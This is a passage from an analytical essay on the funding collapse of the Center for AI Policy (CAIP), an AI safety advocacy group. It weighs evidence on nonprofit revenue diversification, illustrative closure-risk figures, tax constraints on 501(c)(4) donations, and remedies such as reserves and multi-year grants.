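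Fundraising appeals also distort the picture, because an organisation asking for money has reason to stress the danger. In July 2021 Tierney wrote to the Center's supporters "with considerable urgency" about the loss of MacArthur's grant. He later told Inside Philanthropy, "We're very stable in our operations, and we'll adjust accordingly." Anyone who had read only the appeal would have expected a worse outcome, although he may have been playing down the damage in the interview, or the appeal may have worked.

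It would be better to follow every group that lost the same funder, including those that did not make the news. The closest example is the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), based on 62 interviews between December 2022 and July 2024. It covers ten "anchor" organisations that shared $12.8 million in closing grants meant to help them replace the foundation's money. Nearly half had found some replacement funding by the time of the evaluation. Most doubted that they could continue working as before, a couple thought their organisation or the field was in crisis, and a couple were confident.

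The evaluation mentions no closures among the ten, but grantees in another part of the programme reported that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly because money was short.

MacArthur had picked these ten because the field relied on them, and their closing grants averaged almost $1.3 million each, so even this group was not typical. The whole evaluation covered at most 33 of the 94 organisations that Inside Philanthropy counts as having received money from the programme, which leaves out about two-thirds. Those left out probably included smaller groups with less help and less money saved, which were the most likely to close without anyone writing about it.

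## Would diversifying early protect an advocacy group?

The case for diversifying early is mostly about timing. Donors can stop giving for reasons a group does not foresee, but the group must still pay salaries every month. New donors take months to win. Of the five sources that CAIP hoped for in May 2025, only FLI was due to decide within weeks. A group that is visibly running out of money also makes other donors suspicious. It therefore needs to start looking while it still has plenty of money, even though the search seems least urgent then.

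By this standard CAIP started late. It hired a director of development in October 2024, seven months before its money ran out. When it appealed to the public, a donor who had met Green-Lowe at conferences commented that it would be very odd for such an appeal to work. The donor thought that a group that wants more than a million dollars a year has to keep telling potential supporters what it is doing, and that hardly any of CAIP's staff had posted on the forum where it was now asking for money. Green-Lowe answered that CAIP had not seen the general public as a promising source of large sums and had turned to it only as "a last resort". He pointed to CAIP's weekly newsletter, annual report and public events, but conceded that it might have been better to post earlier.

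The delay was understandable because in 2024 an hour with a friendly donor could raise a year's salary, and spending months courting a sceptical foundation would have seemed wasteful. Whether that effort would have protected CAIP depends on how the new donors would have behaved when the old ones left.

### What four funders are worth

Researchers usually measure a non-profit's dependence by its revenue concentration. They square each source's share of income and add up the squares:

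C = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Hung (2019), in *Knowledge Advancement in Nonprofit and Public Management Research*, credits Tuckman and Chang with borrowing this measure from the study of market competition and applying it to non-profits in 1991. A group with one source scores 1. A group with four equal sources scores 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If one source supplies 90% and another 10%, the score is 0.82.

The figures below are illustrative. Each funder has a 30% chance of leaving in a given year, and the group closes if it loses more income than it can bear.

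| Funders | Concentration | Yearly risk of closure if the group can survive losing half its income | Yearly risk if it can survive losing only a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 30% | 30% |
| Four equal funders, deciding independently | 0.25 | 8.4% | 34.8% |
| Four equal funders who decide as one half the time | 0.25 | 19.2% | 32.4% |
| Four equal grants, two of them from the same donor | 0.25 by grant, 0.375 by donor | 15.3% | 36.3% |

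Having four independent funders greatly helps a group that can survive on half its income, because it closes only if three or four of them leave in the same year. But a group that can survive losing only one of the four is slightly worse off than it would be with a single funder, because any two departures will close it.

If funders rely on the same judgement, the flexible group loses about half of its gain from diversifying. Suppose that half the time all four funders follow the same adviser and so stay or leave together. Each still has a 30% chance of leaving, and measured concentration is still 0.25, but the group's risk rises from 8.4% to 19.2%. Sharing a donor has a similar effect, and CAIP's grants from Lightspeed and SFF probably both came from Tallinn. Counting donors instead of grants corrects the measure for shared donors, but there is no such easy correction for funders who take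 advice from the same people.

CAIP's funding fell by more than half in 2025, which would have closed even the flexible group in this example. Green-Lowe also believed that CAIP could not lobby credibly with a much smaller staff. If he was right, CAIP was more like the inflexible group, and having more funders would have helped it little unless it also found a way to work with fewer staff.

### What research on non-profits has found

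Most research on this question counts types of income, such as donations, fees and investments, rather than the number of donors. By that measure, a group with a thousand donors and no other income is just as concentrated as a group with one donor. The findings therefore apply only indirectly to CAIP.

Carroll and Stater (2009), in *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations*, used tax records for almost 300,000 US non-profits from 1991 to 2003 and found that income fluctuated less in those that relied more equally on earnings, investments and contributions. An organisation's size mattered more than its mix of income, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*. In the same article, William Foster, a partner at the consultancy Bridgespan, read Carroll and Stater's results as showing that the first 5% or 10% of diversification matters most.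 For CAIP, that would have meant raising $80,000 to $160,000 a year from sources other than donations, enough to run for two and a half to five weeks.

*How Do Nonprofits Fail?* (Lu, Shon and Zhang, 2019) studied survival directly, rather than steadiness of income. It followed 272,729 US charities between 2005 and 2015 and counted a charity as closed if it stopped filing tax returns and permanently lost its tax exemption, as 9,663 did. After adjustment for size, age, debt, field and local conditions, charities whose income was spread evenly over four types had a closure rate about 40% lower than charities with a single type. About 0.7% of the sample closed in a typical year, so the difference is roughly three closures per thousand charities a year.

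Lu and colleagues warn that this is a correlation. A well-run charity may attract varied income and also survive for other reasons. Their sample contained no 501(c)(4) groups. They also found that closure risk fell and then rose as charities spent a larger share of their budgets on fundraising. This gives some support to hiring a fundraiser, but not to unlimited spending on fundraising.

Narrower studies have had conflicting results. *Does revenue diversification predict financial vulnerability among non-governmental organizations in sub-Saharan Africa?* (Despard, Nafziger-Mayegun and colleagues, 2017) found that organisations with four or more types of income were 87% less likely to be financially vulnerable than those with one. But *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services*, which covers 11,335 US organisations from 2003 to 2020, found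 that diversification made their finances worse.

ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager combined many such results in a 2019 meta-analysis. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, they summarise it for managers, reporting that diversification sometimes helps, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes does harm. The results conflict partly because researchers define financial health differently, for example as growth, stability or survival. Lu and colleagues cite another 2019 meta-analysis, by Lu, Lin and Wang, for the point that most researchers have asked whether diversification is good and few have asked when.

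The best-known evidence against diversifying comes from *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (Foster and Perreault, 2007), which researchers often cite as Foster and Fine. The study identified 144 US non-profits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million in yearly revenue. Of the 110 with good financial data, about 90% had one dominant type of income, which supplied just over 90% of their money on average. Bridgespan staff repeated the study with 297 large non-profits and published almost the same result in *Stanford Social Innovation Review* in 2024.

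This is weaker evidence for relying on one donor than it appears. The large non-profits specialised in one type of income but got it from several funders. Population Services International, a global health charity, got more than 90% of its money from the US aid agency when its revenue was about $4 million. By the time its revenue passed $200 million, it had added the German, British and Dutch governments and the United Nations as funders. The study also included only organisations that succeeded in growing, so it cannot show how many others specialised and failed. Few of those it included resembled CAIP, since foundations were the main funders of just two.

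Smaller nonprofits are a closer match for AI safety advocacy groups. *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding* (Kelley, Senbet and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 175 organisations working on civil rights, the environment and youth services. Of these, 74% got at least half their revenue from one type of income. Civil rights groups relied mainly on foundations, which often support advocacy when governments and companies will not. This suggests seeking grants from many foundations rather than adding a shop or a government contract.

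Diversifying early may be hard for a small organisation. *The crowding-out effect within government funding* examines US international development non-profits from 1995 to 2014. Groups that got more from their main funder got significantly less from other funders of the same type, though the pattern was weaker in larger groups. The other funders may have thought these groups already had enough, or the groups may have stopped looking for more money.

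### What diversifying costs

Every new source of money takes staff time, and many lose money at first. Hung and Hager add that skill in one kind of fundraising does not automatically carry over to another. A group that writes good grant applications may know little about raising small gifts from the public.

In the illustrative example, diversifying helps the flexible group but hurts the inflexible one. Suppose a fundraiser takes up a tenth of the budget and turns one funder into four, who act together half the time. With a single funder and a 30% yearly risk, a group lasts 3.3 years on average. With four funders, the flexible group lasts 5.2 years and does the equivalent of 4.7 years' work after the cost of the fundraiser. The inflexible group lasts 3.1 years and does only 2.8 years' work, less than if it had kept its single funder and hired nobody.

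New donors may also want a different message. Williams, the former CAIP fellow, thought that after CAIP closed, no advocacy group was fully focused on catastrophic risk and willing to describe it in those terms. Groups with wider appeal tend to campaign on more issues. Public First Action, a bipartisan group, for example, works on child safety and support for workers as well as AI risk. CAIP could have courted child safety donors too, but its staff would have had less time for the bill it was founded to pass. But a group with several kinds of donor can more easily refuse any one of them.

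### Who would pay for advocacy in 2026?

An advocacy group can diversify only if other donors are willing to pay for lobbying. In 2025, Williams roughly guessed that advocacy like CAIP's received about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or $20 million a year in total, though he thought the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. That $20 million could have supported about 12 groups of CAIP's size. Five of the seven other groups he reviewed were looking for money.

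Tax rules keep out much of the rest of American philanthropy, about 38% of US giving by Williams's estimate. Private foundations, for example, may give to a 501(c)(4) but must monitor how it spends the money, so many prefer to give to charities.

Wealthy individuals can give to a 501(c)(4), but they can't deduct the gift from their taxes. For someone with an income of $5 million, a $1 million gift to a charity costs about $659,000 after federal tax. At the same cost to the donor, a 501(c)(4) would receive about a third less. The difference is smaller for smaller gifts, because since 2026 donors can deduct only the part of their charitable giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income. For an engineer who earns $3 million and gives away $15,000, the gift costs the same whether it goes to a charity or a 501(c)(4).

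The specialist funders have changed since CAIP closed. SFF's recommended grants rose from $19.9 million in 2024 to about $34 million in 2025. LTFF's managers have closed the fund, partly because they had better uses for their time and partly because unusual grants, including some close to advocacy, were legally awkward for the charity that hosted it. Advocates lost little, since LTFF seems never to have funded a 501(c)(4). Most of its remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a new grant platform that accepts 501(c)(4) applicants. The platform's organizers expect to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round and to hold further rounds about every three months.

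Lightcone Commons brings together Tallinn, Moskovitz, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and several anonymous donors. They choose from a common pool of evaluators, using the method SFF developed, so one evaluator's poor opinion could lose a group several grants at once. A group funded by all of these donors would still face this risk, despite having a low concentration score. The donors may still disagree somewhat, because each decides which evaluators to trust.

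Coefficient Giving has called for more funders to enter the field. Its public grants include $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024, but little else for 501(c)(4) groups. The largest new source of money is the AI industry. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, as much as Williams's estimate for the whole field in a year, and grantmakers expect AI company employees to give away billions of dollars.

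These donors would be new to most advocacy groups, but many hold their wealth in shares of the same few companies, so a fall in AI stocks would hit them all. A law as strong as CAIP's model bill could also reduce the value of those shares. Some employees may want such a law anyway, but until several have paid for that kind of lobbying, a group would be unwise to hire on the assumption that they will.

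### Practical remedies

Small donors are the least likely to withdraw together, but CAIP would have needed 16,000 of them giving $100 a year. If one in twenty of its 1,400 newsletter subscribers had given $100, CAIP would have raised $7,000, less than two days' costs. Mass fundraising suits organisations with members and a simple message. Foster and Perreault cite the National Wild Turkey Federation, whose 500,000 members, mostly hunters, raise about 80% of its income at more than 2,000 local events a year. PauseAI US, which has over 15 local groups campaigning for a halt to the most advanced AI, is closer to that model than CAIP was. ControlAI, which lobbies on extinction risk, instead accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more.

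A companion 501(c)(3) charity would have given CAIP access to more funders. CAIP's reported lobbying came to less than a quarter of its 2025 budget, and the charity could have raised money from foundations and donor-advised funds for much of the rest, such as research reports and educational events. It could not have paid for all of the rest, because tax law also counts work done to prepare for lobbying as lobbying. The charity had to exist before the crisis, but in May 2025 CAIP's was still waiting for a decision from the tax authority. A new tax status also would not have changed the minds of funders who doubted CAIP's political skill.

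Donors could help by promising six months' notice of whether they will renew. This would be a small burden on them and would give a group time to cut its payroll while it still has cash. But only existing donors can give such notice, and most of CAIP's known refusals came from funders that had apparently never supported it. CAIP could still have asked its private donors in autumn 2024 whether they meant to give again. If it had treated silence as a refusal, it might not have expanded to ten staff.

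Multi-year grants offer more protection, especially if they end at different times. According to Bridgespan's 2024 article in Stanford Social Innovation Review, organisations funded mainly by philanthropy may be financially vulnerable without multi-year grants. If each of the four funders in the illustrative example makes two-year grants, and two grants expire each year, the group keeps half its income for another year even if all the funders turn against it together. The inflexible group then closes only if both of the funders due to decide that year leave. If funders act together half the time, and the group replaces any funders it loses, its risk of closing falls from 32.4% to 19.5%. However, donors must keep funding a group they may have come to doubt.

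A reserve doesn't depend on anyone's promise, and it protects a group whether its funders leave separately or together. CAIP needed four months' costs, or $532,000, to keep its full team from the start of June 2025 until SFF could pay at the end of September, and $665,000 to last until the end of October. Saving that much would have taken between a quarter and a third of all the money CAIP ever raised, and some donors might have given less to a group with so much in the bank.

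Even then, an SFF grant as large as the first would have paid for only about two more months. The reserve would have lasted much longer if CAIP had also cut its staff. With six posts costing a total of $80,000 a month, the $532,000 would have lasted until mid-December, long enough to hear from SFF and probably from the Siegel Foundation.
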